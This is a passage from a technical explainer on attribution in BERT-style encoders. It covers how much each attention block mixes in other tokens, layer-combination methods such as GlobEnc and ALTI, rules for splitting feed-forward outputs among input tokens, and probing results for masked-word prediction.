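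If the last layers supply a large part of the final vector, they should have a strong effect on playing strength. But a short vector can also change which move has the highest score, so playing strength is only indirect evidence of each layer's share.

### Recent encoders

A brief search in October 2026 found no measurements of sublayer contributions in ModernBERT or any other recent Pre-LN encoder. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) has the closest result. It trained probes to recover sentence structure from several models, including ModernBERT-base, and notes that normalization bounds the length of the running sum in Post-LN models but not in Pre-LN ones.

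The paper also tested whether this growth affects what probes can recover. In one comparison on a Pre-LN model, a probe on the raw running sum recovered at best 77.55% of the links between words in a sentence's syntax tree, and a probe on the normalized vectors recovered 77.41%. Their results differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the sum grew sharply. Syntactic information can therefore remain about equally accessible even when the vectors' lengths change a lot.

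The best test of normalization's effect would compare two encoders that differ in as little else as possible. Xiong and colleagues trained Post-LN and Pre-LN versions of BERT-base on the same text, though with different learning-rate schedules, and compared their losses and scores on two language tasks. Computing the layer shares for such a pair would show how much of the late layers' advantage remains after training. If the estimate with a fixed relative size is roughly right for BERT, the last four layers should account for well over half of the embedding in the Post-LN model, and closer to a third in the Pre-LN model unless its later modules learn longer outputs.

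## How much an attention block takes from other tokens

A layer's share includes everything its two modules add, whether it comes from the token itself or from other tokens. Separating these two sources requires looking inside an attention block, which consists of an attention module, its residual connection and layer normalization. In BERT-base, the vector a block takes from other tokens is about a quarter as long as the vector it keeps from the token itself. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in 2021 by extending a method they had introduced a year earlier.

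### Lengths instead of weights

The 2020 method, norm-based analysis, measures a token's contribution to a head by the length of $\alpha f(x)$, the weighted and transformed vector, instead of by the weight $\alpha$ alone. How much this matters depends on how widely the lengths of $f(x)$ vary. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these lengths within a head is on average 22% of the mean. At that level of variation, if two tokens have equal weights but one's $f(x)$ is a standard deviation longer than the mean and the other's is a standard deviation shorter, the first token contributes about 1.6 times as much.

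For some tokens, large weights also tend to fall on short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it is only −0.06.

Common words also have shorter transformed vectors $f(x)$. A word's frequency rank, counted from the most common word, has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of $f(x)$ but only 0.06 with the attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors and hardly changes their weights.

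A translation test suggests that the lengths are more informative than the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the longest vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with lengths, where lower is better. The standard word-alignment program fast_align scored 28.4.

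### The context-mixing ratio

The 2021 version adds the other two parts of the block. The residual connection contributes the token's own vector $x_t$. The normalization acts on each summand separately: it subtracts the summand's own mean, divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum and multiplies by the gain. With $N$ for these three steps, the block's output consists of constant biases and two vectors:

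$$u_t = N\Big(\sum_{t' \neq t} \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t,t'}\, f_k(x_{t'})\Big), \qquad w_t = N\Big(x_t + \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t,t}\, f_k(x_t)\Big)$$

Here $k$ indexes the heads. The vector $u_t$ comes from the other tokens. The vector $w_t$ comes from the token itself, partly through the residual connection and partly through attention to its own position. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

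$$r_t = \frac{\|u_t\|}{\|u_t\| + \|w_t\|}$$

It is 0 if the block takes nothing from other tokens and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed this ratio for every token and block on 992 Wikipedia sequences, which average 122 tokens, with some tokens masked as in BERT's training. They compared it with four simpler measures that leave out parts of the block.

| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
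|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths with residual and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The first figure depends a lot on the length of the text. A head that spread its attention evenly over 122 tokens would give 121/122, or 99.2%, to the other tokens. The third row is half the first because it uses Abnar and Zuidema's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so it isn't an independent measurement.

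The large drop comes from including the residual connection in the measurement. In a made-up example with about the same proportions, suppose the vector entering the block has length 10, the other tokens together add a vector of length 3, and attention to the token's own position adds 0.5 in the direction of the input. The ratio is 3/3.5, or 86%, for attention alone and 3/13.5, or 22%, with the residual included. Normalization would lower it to 18.8% if it shortened the vector from the other tokens by about a fifth relative to the token's own vector.

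Individual ratios in BERT-base range from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the mean barely changes across 25 copies trained from different random seeds.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low mixing explains why other researchers could remove or flatten many attention patterns with little loss. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a short vector can still matter to later modules. The low ratio also fits the training task, because most tokens in a text are unmasked and correct, and for these BERT mainly has to reproduce its input.

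### Why the attention output is short

If attention returned a vector as long as its input, the ratio with the residual would be around 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the actual ratio is much lower, and a third reason why it drops further after normalization.

The first is that the value and output matrices can shrink vectors. To estimate by how much, they assume that all heads use the same attention weights, so that the heads' transformations add up to a single one. For a random input of $d$ numbers, the expected change in length is then roughly

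$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{d}}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the transformation stretches or shrinks vectors along $d$ perpendicular directions. With two directions and factors of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the result is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. For BERT-base it averages 0.88 over the layers.

This shrinking is far too small to explain the measured ratio of 22.3%. If attention did nothing else, its vector would be 0.88 times as long as the residual, and the ratio would be 47%.

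The second reason is the cancellation between weights and vector lengths. A head's weights add up to 1, so any weight on a separator's short vector is unavailable for longer ones. Averaging probably also shortens the output, since the transformed vectors point in different directions. For instance, the average of four perpendicular vectors of equal length is half as long as each of them. Kobayashi and colleagues don't separate this effect from the others.

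The third reason concerns normalization. Dividing both vectors by the same standard deviation leaves their ratio unchanged, but the gains can change it because they differ between coordinates. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the gains in BERT-base increase the residual's contribution relative to the attention output's.

### Other model sizes

Models of other sizes help test these explanations. The last column of the table below gives the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't compute it for RoBERTa, whose training text is hard to reproduce.

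| Model | Layers | Mean mixing ratio | Change in length from the matrices | Correlation with frequency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 1.86 | 0.24 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 0.87 | −0.02 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 0.88 | −0.54 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 0.80 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 1.30 | – |
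| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.94 | – |

The three BERT models with 2 or 4 layers mix more per block than the larger ones, and their matrices lengthen vectors instead of shrinking them. RoBERTa doesn't fit this pattern. RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen vectors by 30%, yet it mixes less than BERT-base, and the larger RoBERTa mixes more than the smaller one. A model can therefore have a low mixing ratio even if its matrices don't shrink vectors.

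The effect of the gains also varies between models. Including normalization lowers the ratio from 19.1% to 14.9% in BERT-large, but only from 19.8% to 19.7% in RoBERTa-large.

The frequency pattern holds only in the two largest BERT models. The most common word has rank 1, so a negative correlation with rank means that common words take relatively more from their context and rare words keep more of their own vector. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with the practice of giving common words less weight when summarizing a text, and suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn this pattern. The result also depends on whether the measure includes normalization. Without it, the correlation is −0.84 in BERT-base and −0.41 in BERT-medium, but including it makes the correlation in BERT-medium disappear.

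### Depth and special tokens

The mixing ratio tends to be higher in the early layers. Its rank correlation with depth is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base.

Masked positions are an exception, with ratios of 19 to 30% in the middle and late layers of BERT-base, compared with an average of 15 to 20% over all tokens. This makes sense because a masked position has no word of its own to preserve, and BERT has to predict the missing word from the rest of the text. Masked positions also had relatively high ratios in the other models and on other texts.

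The classification token's ratio peaks in one of the last two layers of BERT-base, but in the first layer of both RoBERTa models. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that RoBERTa isn't trained to recognize consecutive passages, the task for which BERT uses this token. That can't fully explain the difference, because BERT-large is trained on the task and the ratio still peaks in its first layer. However, the ratio does stay fairly high in BERT-large's later layers.

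### Why 18.8% doesn't conflict with an attention share of 0.3

The attention term's share of up to 0.3 in BERT's embeddings is compatible with each block taking so little from other tokens, because the share and the mixing ratio measure different things. The mixing ratio describes a single block, while the attention term adds up the outputs of all attention modules so far. The attention term also includes what each head copies from the token's own position, which the mixing ratio counts as the token's own contribution. The ratio compares lengths, while a share also depends on direction.

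A rough calculation puts them on the same scale. At a ratio of 18.8%, the vector from the other tokens is 0.23 times as long as the token's own vector. If the two are at right angles, the other tokens' share of the block's output, leaving out the constant biases, is

$$\frac{0.23^2}{1 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.05$$

Twelve such blocks in a row, with nothing between them, would bring the total to $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. The feed-forward modules reduce this because they add vectors of their own. According to the earlier estimate from the input share, a layer keeps about 77% of every old share. If the attention sublayer keeps 95%, the feed-forward sublayer keeps 81%. Summing over the 12 layers gives

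$$0.05 \times 0.81 \times \left(1 + 0.77 + 0.77^2 + \dots + 0.77^{11}\right) \approx 0.17$$

A small contribution in each block can add up to about 17% of the final embedding. Attention to the token's own position, and outputs that point partly in the direction of the embedding, could raise the attention share. The actual share depends on how the ratios and angles vary between layers, but an average ratio of 18.8% is compatible with a share of up to 30%.

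The other 81% also includes context from other tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the residual connection carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with context. The mixing ratio counts that context as the token's own, so it measures how much new material a block takes from other positions but understates how much of the resulting vector depends on other words.

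### Combining layers with GlobEnc

Tracing a contribution back to the input words requires following it through all the layers. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) does this in two steps.

GlobEnc first extends the measurement from the attention block to almost the whole layer. It takes the vector that position $t'$ contributes to position $t$ after the first normalization, applies the second normalization in the same way, and uses the length of the result as the contribution of $t'$ to $t$. It leaves out the output of the feed-forward module, which can't be split exactly by position. That output still affects the standard deviation that the second normalization divides by, but this divisor is the same for all contributions to a given position, so their relative lengths don't change.

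The second step puts the lengths for layer $\ell$ into a matrix $A_\ell$, with one row for each receiving position, and multiplies the matrices together:

$$R_1 = A_1, \qquad R_\ell = A_\ell R_{\ell-1}$$

Multiplying these shares across layers is Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, except that they used attention weights and assumed that the residual and attention each contribute half. If each of two tokens keeps 0.8 of itself and takes 0.2 from the other in every layer, the shares after two layers are 0.68 from itself and 0.32 from the other, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After 12 layers, the two tokens contribute almost equally to both positions.

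If every block keeps the average proportion, the path that stays at one position through the whole network has a weight of $0.812^{12}$, or 8%, in BERT-base, compared with 39% in BERT-tiny and 2% in BERT-large. The larger models take less from context per block, but more overall because they have more blocks.

Rollout is an approximation because it multiplies lengths and ignores directions. It treats the vector at "dog" as a fixed blend of input words and assumes that every later head passes the blend on in the same proportions. But a head's value matrix may keep the part that came from "my" and drop the rest.

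### How well GlobEnc works

Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). They ranked the input tokens by their contribution to the final embedding of the classification token, then compared this ranking with one from gradient × input. That method multiplies each component of a token's starting vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average rank correlation, with rollout applied in every row.

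| What each layer's scores include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Lengths, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from using lengths and the actual residual. Combining layers also helps, since the last layer's scores alone have a correlation of only 0.41 on SST-2. GlobEnc also outperformed the other variants in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task.

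The collapse in the fourth row casts some doubt on the 18.8% figure, because both include only the first normalization. Modarressi and colleagues found that where one of a layer's two normalizations has an unusually large gain, the other often has an unusually small one, and they suspect that the effects partly cancel. The first normalization lowers the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%, but this reduction may therefore not last to the end of the layer. Either figure supports the conclusion that a block takes much less from other tokens than it keeps.

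Agreement with gradients is also a weak test, because gradient methods give different results from one another. GlobEnc does less well in tests that remove words from the input. In the deletion test by Ferrando and colleagues, the average fall in probability on SST-2 was 0.074 with the original rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc, 0.199 with gradient × input and 0.317 with their own distance-based method, ALTI. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, so the reason GlobEnc needs it may be that GlobEnc uses lengths, which are sensitive to extreme coordinates.

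*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports a worse result. The test used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of a masked word, as "Kristen" requires "has", not "have". It blanked out each word in turn and compared the drop in the correct form's probability with the scores of several methods. For the pretrained BERT, the rank correlation with these drops was −0.01 for GlobEnc, 0.17 for ALTI and 0.26 for Value Zeroing, the paper's own method. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vectors to zero in a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the layer's output changes. This kind of test may favour Value Zeroing, because both work by removal. ALTI has no such advantage and still did better than GlobEnc in both papers, so it is the better choice for ranking input words.

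## Splitting the feed-forward term

The feed-forward term makes up the largest share of BERT's final embedding, but we can't tell from that share where the term's content came from. What a feed-forward module adds at "bank" may depend partly on "river" and partly on "bank" itself. We can divide attention outputs exactly by origin, but GELU prevents this for feed-forward outputs, so we have to choose a convention for dividing them.

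### How close the modules are to linear

The problem would disappear if the modules behaved almost linearly. GELU hardly changes large positive numbers, so training could have produced weights that make a feed-forward module nearly a matrix multiplication. Mickus and colleagues tested this on the Europarl sample they used to calculate the shares. For each module of BERT-base, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the module's standardized output from its standardized input.

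Depending on the layer, using one matrix per module left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, which is far too much for a sum that is supposed to be exact. Overfitting can't have changed these figures much, since each output number has only 769 fitted coefficients for almost 900,000 examples. Mickus and colleagues conclude that BERT actively exploits the non-linearity.

### One line per hidden unit

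A single linear map for all tokens fails, but one can use a different map for each token. GELU acts separately on each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of the module, called hidden units. Suppose the module's input is a sum of parts, such as one vector per input token. A hidden unit then receives

$$u = \sum_j u_j + b$$

where $u_j$ is what part $j$ supplies after multiplication by $W_1$, and $b$ is the unit's inner bias. For this unit and this token, choose a slope $a$ and write

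$$\phi(u) = \sum_j a\,u_j + r, \qquad r = \phi(u) - a\,(u - b)$$

Part $j$ gets $a\,u_j$, where $a$ is the slope, and the remainder $r$ is the difference between the total and the sum of these shares. Multiplying by $W_2$ turns these numbers into vectors of the same width as the embedding, and the remainders can go into the bias term. The sum is exact for any slope, so the methods differ mainly in the slope they choose.

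The simplest choice is $a = 1$, which treats the effect of the non-linearity as an added offset. Mickus and colleagues suggest this in a footnote for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

The same identity holds for GELU. The drawback of this choice is that it credits parts even in units that output 0. If the parts add up to −5 and there is no bias, ReLU outputs 0, but the parts still receive a total of −5 and the offset adds 5 back. This choice also multiplies every part by the fixed matrix $W_1W_2$, which shouldn't explain more of the variance than the fitted maps did.

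*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the tangent line to $\phi$ at the observed value $u$. The slope is the derivative, $a = \phi'(u)$, and the intercept, $\phi(u) - \phi'(u)\,u$, is added to the bias term along with the biases. The intercepts vary with the text in thousands of hidden units, so the earlier bound of 50 dimensions no longer applies to the bias term.

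Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, use integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the derivative along the way. With a baseline of zero, input $j$ of a function $F$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(s\,x)\, ds$$

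These amounts add up to $F(x) - F(0)$. Since GELU(0) is 0, they account for the whole output of a hidden unit if the bias also counts as an input.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the line from the origin through the observed point, which has slope $a = \phi(u)/u$. For GELU this slope is $\Phi(u)$, the probability in GELU's definition, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

### One unit worked out

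A ReLU unit with inputs 3 and −2 and bias −0.5 receives a total of 0.5 and outputs 0.5. The tangent at that point has slope 1 and intercept 0, so the inputs contribute 3 and −2 to the output and the bias contributes −0.5.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the bias stays fixed or grows from zero with the two inputs. If it stays fixed, the unit receives $s - 0.5$, which is negative for the first half of the path, where the derivative is 0. The derivative is 1 in the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the inputs get 1.5 and −1. If the bias grows with the inputs, the unit receives $0.5s$ and the derivative is 1 along the whole path. The inputs then get 3 and −2 and the bias gets −0.5, the same as with the tangent.

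The table gives the credits for this unit and for a GELU unit with the same inputs and bias, whose output is 0.35. The remainder includes the credit for the bias.

| Rule | Slope | ReLU: 3 | ReLU: −2 | ReLU: remainder | GELU: 3 | GELU: −2 | GELU: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | $1$ | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | −2 | −0.65 |
| Tangent | $\phi'(u)$ | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.60 | −1.73 | −0.52 |
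| Line through the origin | $\phi(u)/u$ | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 2.07 | −1.38 | −0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, bias fixed | $\frac{\phi(u)-\phi(b)}{u-b}$ | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.15 |

Every row adds up to the unit's output, apart from rounding, so we can't use the sums to determine which rule is right. The credits also don't match the effect of removing an input. Removing the 3 would lower the ReLU unit's output by only 0.5, to 0, while removing the −2 would raise it by 2, to 2.5.

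In each row, the two inputs have the same ratio of 3 to −2, so they compare the same way within a unit whatever slope is chosen. The slope does change how much each unit counts in the module's output and how much goes to the remainder.

For ReLU, the tangent and the line through the origin always agree, but for GELU their slopes can have opposite signs. GELU decreases as $u$ rises to about −0.75, where it reaches its minimum. At $u = -1$, the tangent has slope −0.08 and the line through the origin has slope 0.16, so a part that contributes 1 to $u$ is assigned −0.08 under the tangent rule and 0.16 under the other. The tangent describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, not how to divide the existing output among the parts.

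### Integrated gradients and DecompX use the same slope

Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as an input and start from zero. The derivative of $\phi(u)$ is then the same for every input, and its average along the path is

$$\int_0^1 \phi'(s\,u)\, ds = \frac{\phi(u)}{u}$$

This is the slope of the line through the origin. Kobayashi and colleagues describe DecompX's rule as a coarse linear approximation and their own as free of approximation, but the two rules are the same for this step. Kobayashi's team computed the integral numerically, although one division per hidden unit would have been enough.

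The two methods do differ in how they treat biases. Kobayashi and colleagues keep them as a separate term. DecompX divides each bias vector among the input tokens by a rule called AbsDot, which gives token $k$ the fraction

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_{k'} |b \cdot z_{k'}|}$$

where $z_k$ is the vector from token $k$ just before the bias is added. If the ReLU unit above were the whole vector, the inputs would get 60% and 40% of the bias, which makes their credits 2.7 and −2.2. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule because it favours long vectors that line up with the bias, and support it only with preliminary tests.

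The Shapley value is another way to divide an output exactly. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages the change each one makes over all possible orders. In the ReLU example, it gives 1.75 and −1 to the inputs and −0.25 to the bias. Kobayashi and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients in BERT-tiny on ten short texts and got similar results for how much each component changes the mixing of tokens. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra token. A text of 15 tokens took over 15 minutes with the Shapley value and less than a second with integrated gradients.

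For BERT, the line through the origin is a sensible default because it needs no intercept and never reverses the sign of a part. Repeating the calculation with the tangent would show whether a result depends on the choice of slope.

### Following each token through the whole network

With a rule for splitting the output of the feed-forward modules, one can carry a separate vector for each input token through every layer. Attention multiplies these vectors by its weights and matrices, normalization divides them by the observed standard deviation, and the feed-forward module applies the chosen slopes. The resulting token-wise decomposition has no feed-forward term, because each module's output is divided among the input tokens and the biases. The parts sum exactly to the embedding, but the method treats the attention weights, standard deviations and slopes as fixed, although they also depend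 on the tokens.

Oh and Schuler use such a sum for decoders. They subtract one token's contribution from the scores for the next word and measure how far the word's log probability falls. In OPT, a decoder with 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient size. Their regressions suggest that the model relies mostly on words that tend to occur together, and less on grammatical links or phrases that refer to the same thing.

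DecompX continues the sum through the classification layers of a fine-tuned BERT, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and a class's token scores add up to the model's score for that class. Modarressi and colleagues tested it on four tasks by masking the highest-scoring tokens and recording how far the predicted class's probability fell. The table gives the average fall over all masking rates, and a larger fall is better. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

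| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward modules | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients over the whole model | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX is the best of these for explaining a classifier's decision. On SST-2, keeping only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest lowered accuracy by 2.64% from 92.89%. The next-best vector-based method lowered it by 7.34%.

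The experiments support including the feed-forward modules in some way, but they don't show that this slope is the best choice, because Modarressi and colleagues didn't try others. Adding the modules to GlobEnc helped only a little. Removing them from DecompX lowered its score significantly, but removing the classification layers lowered it more. GlobEnc and ALTI don't include those layers or the sign of a token's effect, so part of DecompX's lead over them comes from describing the model's decision instead of the embedding.

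The biases had only a slight effect on the masking test. In one example, including them shifted the scores relative to zero without changing the order of the tokens, so some tokens switched between appearing to support the prediction and appearing to oppose it. The sign of a small score is therefore hard to trust.

### What feed-forward modules do to the mixing of tokens

A feed-forward module takes only one position as input, but the vector there already contains parts from several tokens. If the module lengthens the part from "river" and shortens the part from "bank", it changes the mixture without using any other position. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this by extending their norm-based analysis of attention. For each pair of tokens, they computed the length of the vector that one contributes to the other, before and after each component. Their change score is 1 minus the rank correlation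 between the two sets of lengths, so it is 0 if the order of all pairs stays the same.

Averaged over the layers, the feed-forward modules had a change score of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, a Pre-LN decoder. Normalization had higher scores, 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward modules changed the mixture most in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

The pairs that the modules strengthened most were often parts of one expression. In BERT's first two layers, they included "soap" and "opera", "outer" and "space", and "national" and "guard", as well as pieces of a single word. In layer 11, many were two copies of the same word. One of the researchers sorted the top pairs into categories by hand, so the proportions are uncertain. Co-occurrence frequency doesn't explain the pattern, since its rank correlation with the strengthening ranged from only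 0.06 to 0.14 across layers.

Much of this change disappeared after the residual connection and the next normalization, which left the mixture close to what it had been before the feed-forward module. The residual connection dilutes the change because in most layers the vector it carries is more than twice as long as the module's output. This fits the earlier estimate that a sublayer adds a vector about 0.37 times as long as its input. The dilution is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT. Even with this dilution, the twelve feed-forward outputs can still add up to the largest term.

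Normalization removes more of the change because the modules' outputs have extreme values in a few coordinates where the gains are small. In the BERT layers with large changes, the correlation between a coordinate's gain and the average size of the module's output there was between −0.45 and −0.78. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the lowest gains (about eight of 768), the modules' change score dropped by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and to just 0.02 in GPT-2.

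Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these coordinates hold signals for possible changes, which normalization then usually erases, and they take this as a sign of redundancy. A simpler explanation is that length overstates the change, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate a length, and here normalization shrinks those coordinates. The mixture at the end of the layer is therefore a better guide to what a feed-forward module contributes than the mixture right after the module.

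### Combining the two halves of a layer

Multiplying the separately measured contributions of attention and of the rest of the layer should ideally reproduce the contributions for the whole layer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) tested this in *LIG*, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank. They split each layer at the outputs of its 12 attention heads, so the second part contains the attention output matrix, both residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward module.

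They applied integrated gradients to each half, using the distance between the actual output and the baseline output as the function to explain. Write $A_{i,j,k}$ for the fraction of head $k$'s output at position $j$ that comes from token $i$, and $M_{k,j}$ for the fraction of the layer's output at $j$ that comes from head $k$. The combined contribution of token $i$ is

$$\hat c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} A_{i,j,k}\, M_{k,j}$$

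Suzuki and colleagues compared these numbers with the ones they got by applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once. Each set adds up to 1 over the tokens. If no contribution is negative, the greatest possible distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance found was 0.769, which is poor agreement. The smallest distance was 0.214 when the baseline replaced every token's vector with the vector at position $j$. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second baseline leaves the vector at $j$ unchanged and so gives the token at $j$ a contribution of zero.

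The residual connection probably explains much of the disagreement under the zero baseline. The combined calculation holds the residual vector fixed and counts only what passes through the heads, while the whole-layer calculation also counts what the residual connection carries as part of a token's contribution. Since a block keeps much more of a token's own vector than it takes from other tokens, this omission should matter a lot. The study therefore doesn't rule out combining attention and feed-forward contributions. It found that the result depends heavily on the baseline, mainly the one for attention. Switching between the two best baselines for the second half changed the distance by only about 0.001.

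### Which earlier components drive a hidden unit

One can avoid choosing a slope by stopping just before the non-linearity. What a hidden unit receives is an exact sum over everything earlier in the network, given the observed standard deviation. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use this for four sizes of GPT-2 and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, all Pre-LN decoders. For a hidden unit with input weights $w$ and bias $b$, they write

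$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w \cdot v_s) + b$$

Here $Z$ is the standard deviation, $v_s$ is the fixed vector that an earlier component $s$ adds (with its mean removed), and $c_s$ is how strongly the component is active. A component can be an earlier hidden unit or one of the numbers that an attention module multiplies by its output matrix. They rank the components by how much their contributions vary across texts:

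$$R_s = (w \cdot v_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s / Z)$$

They then kept the highest-ranked components and the embeddings, and replaced every other component's activity with its average. With only 5% of the components kept, the score for telling active units from inactive ones was still above 0.9 in most layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping a random 25% gave scores of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

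A unit in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 earlier components, so the 5% is still roughly 2,150 components, though many of those are inactive for any given text.

Units in the first layer depended mostly on the word and position embeddings, and keeping 1% of the other components was nearly enough. In later layers, a disproportionate number of a unit's important components usually came from the layers just before it. When Knittel and Pfister applied the selection in every layer at once, the largest models needed more components. In those models, choosing components separately for each unit lost its advantage over keeping the most variable ones when about 15% of components were kept, compared with 5 to 10% in the two smallest GPT-2 models.

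These experiments show that a small set of components is enough to predict a unit's activity, but another set might also be enough. Knittel and Pfister did not test BERT, where each $v_s$ would also have to account for the gains and standard deviations of all the normalizations in between. Because those normalizations shrink old terms whenever a module adds a new one, BERT's hidden units may depend even more on the layers just before them.

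## Whether a large term is one the model uses

A term can make up much of BERT's final embedding yet hold little of the information BERT needs to predict a word. Mickus and colleagues tested what each term is useful for by giving classifiers each of the four terms alone and every sum of two or more, for 15 combinations including the full embedding. They tested each combination on three tasks: predicting masked words, distinguishing the senses of a word, and recognizing names.

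### Predicting masked words

For the first task, they randomly picked 15% of the word pieces in their Europarl sample and applied the 80/10/10 split used in BERT's training. They then tried to predict the original word piece from each combination of terms at that position.

They tested this with both BERT's own output layer and a new linear one, which they trained from scratch on 107,815 examples, five times for each combination. Always guessing "the" would be right about 6% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in percent and, for the new layer, the standard deviation over the five runs.

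| Terms used | BERT's own layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.08 | 15.06 ± 0.34 |
| Attention | 39.64 | 49.28 ± 0.51 |
| Feed-forward | 1.36 | 53.77 ± 0.15 |
| Bias | 4.44 | 9.72 ± 0.32 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 22.20 | 55.51 ± 0.07 |
| Feed-forward and bias | 48.78 | 53.69 ± 0.20 |
| All except input | 57.17 | 55.53 ± 0.22 |
| All except attention | 49.41 | 54.03 ± 0.06 |
| All except feed-forward | 35.23 | 49.33 ± 0.52 |
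| All except bias | 32.45 | 55.49 ± 0.38 |
| All four | 57.33 | 55.69 ± 0.15 |

With the new layer, the feed-forward term is the most useful one on its own, and leaving it out lowers accuracy the most, which matches its large share. Mickus and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward modules make BERT better at this task. They connect this result to Geva and colleagues' argument that these modules update the probabilities of words across the whole vocabulary.

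But the attention term is almost as useful, and adding it to the feed-forward term raises the accuracy by less than two percentage points. The new layer can learn mostly the same things from either term.

The input term's accuracy of 15.06% is about what a classifier would get by reading the answer at the 10% of positions with an unchanged word and guessing "the" at the 80% with a mask, where it can do little better. Guessing "the" is right about 6% of the time, so this would give an accuracy of about 10% + 0.8 × 6%, or 14.8%.

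### Why deleting the bias term does so much damage

With BERT's own layer, the feed-forward term alone gets only 1.36% accuracy, worse than always guessing "the", although it holds enough information for the new layer to get over 53%. Adding the bias term raises the accuracy of BERT's own layer to 48.78%. Of the four terms, removing the bias term from the full embedding does the most damage, even though its share is at most 0.23.

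The bias term probably matters mainly as a fixed offset. It consists of fixed vectors in varying amounts, so a large part of it should be similar at every position. BERT's output layer learned its weights on embeddings that always included this offset. Removing it makes the scores of some words too high and others too low at every position. A newly trained layer can learn to compensate for the missing offset, and it loses only 0.2 points without the bias term, which is within the spread between runs.

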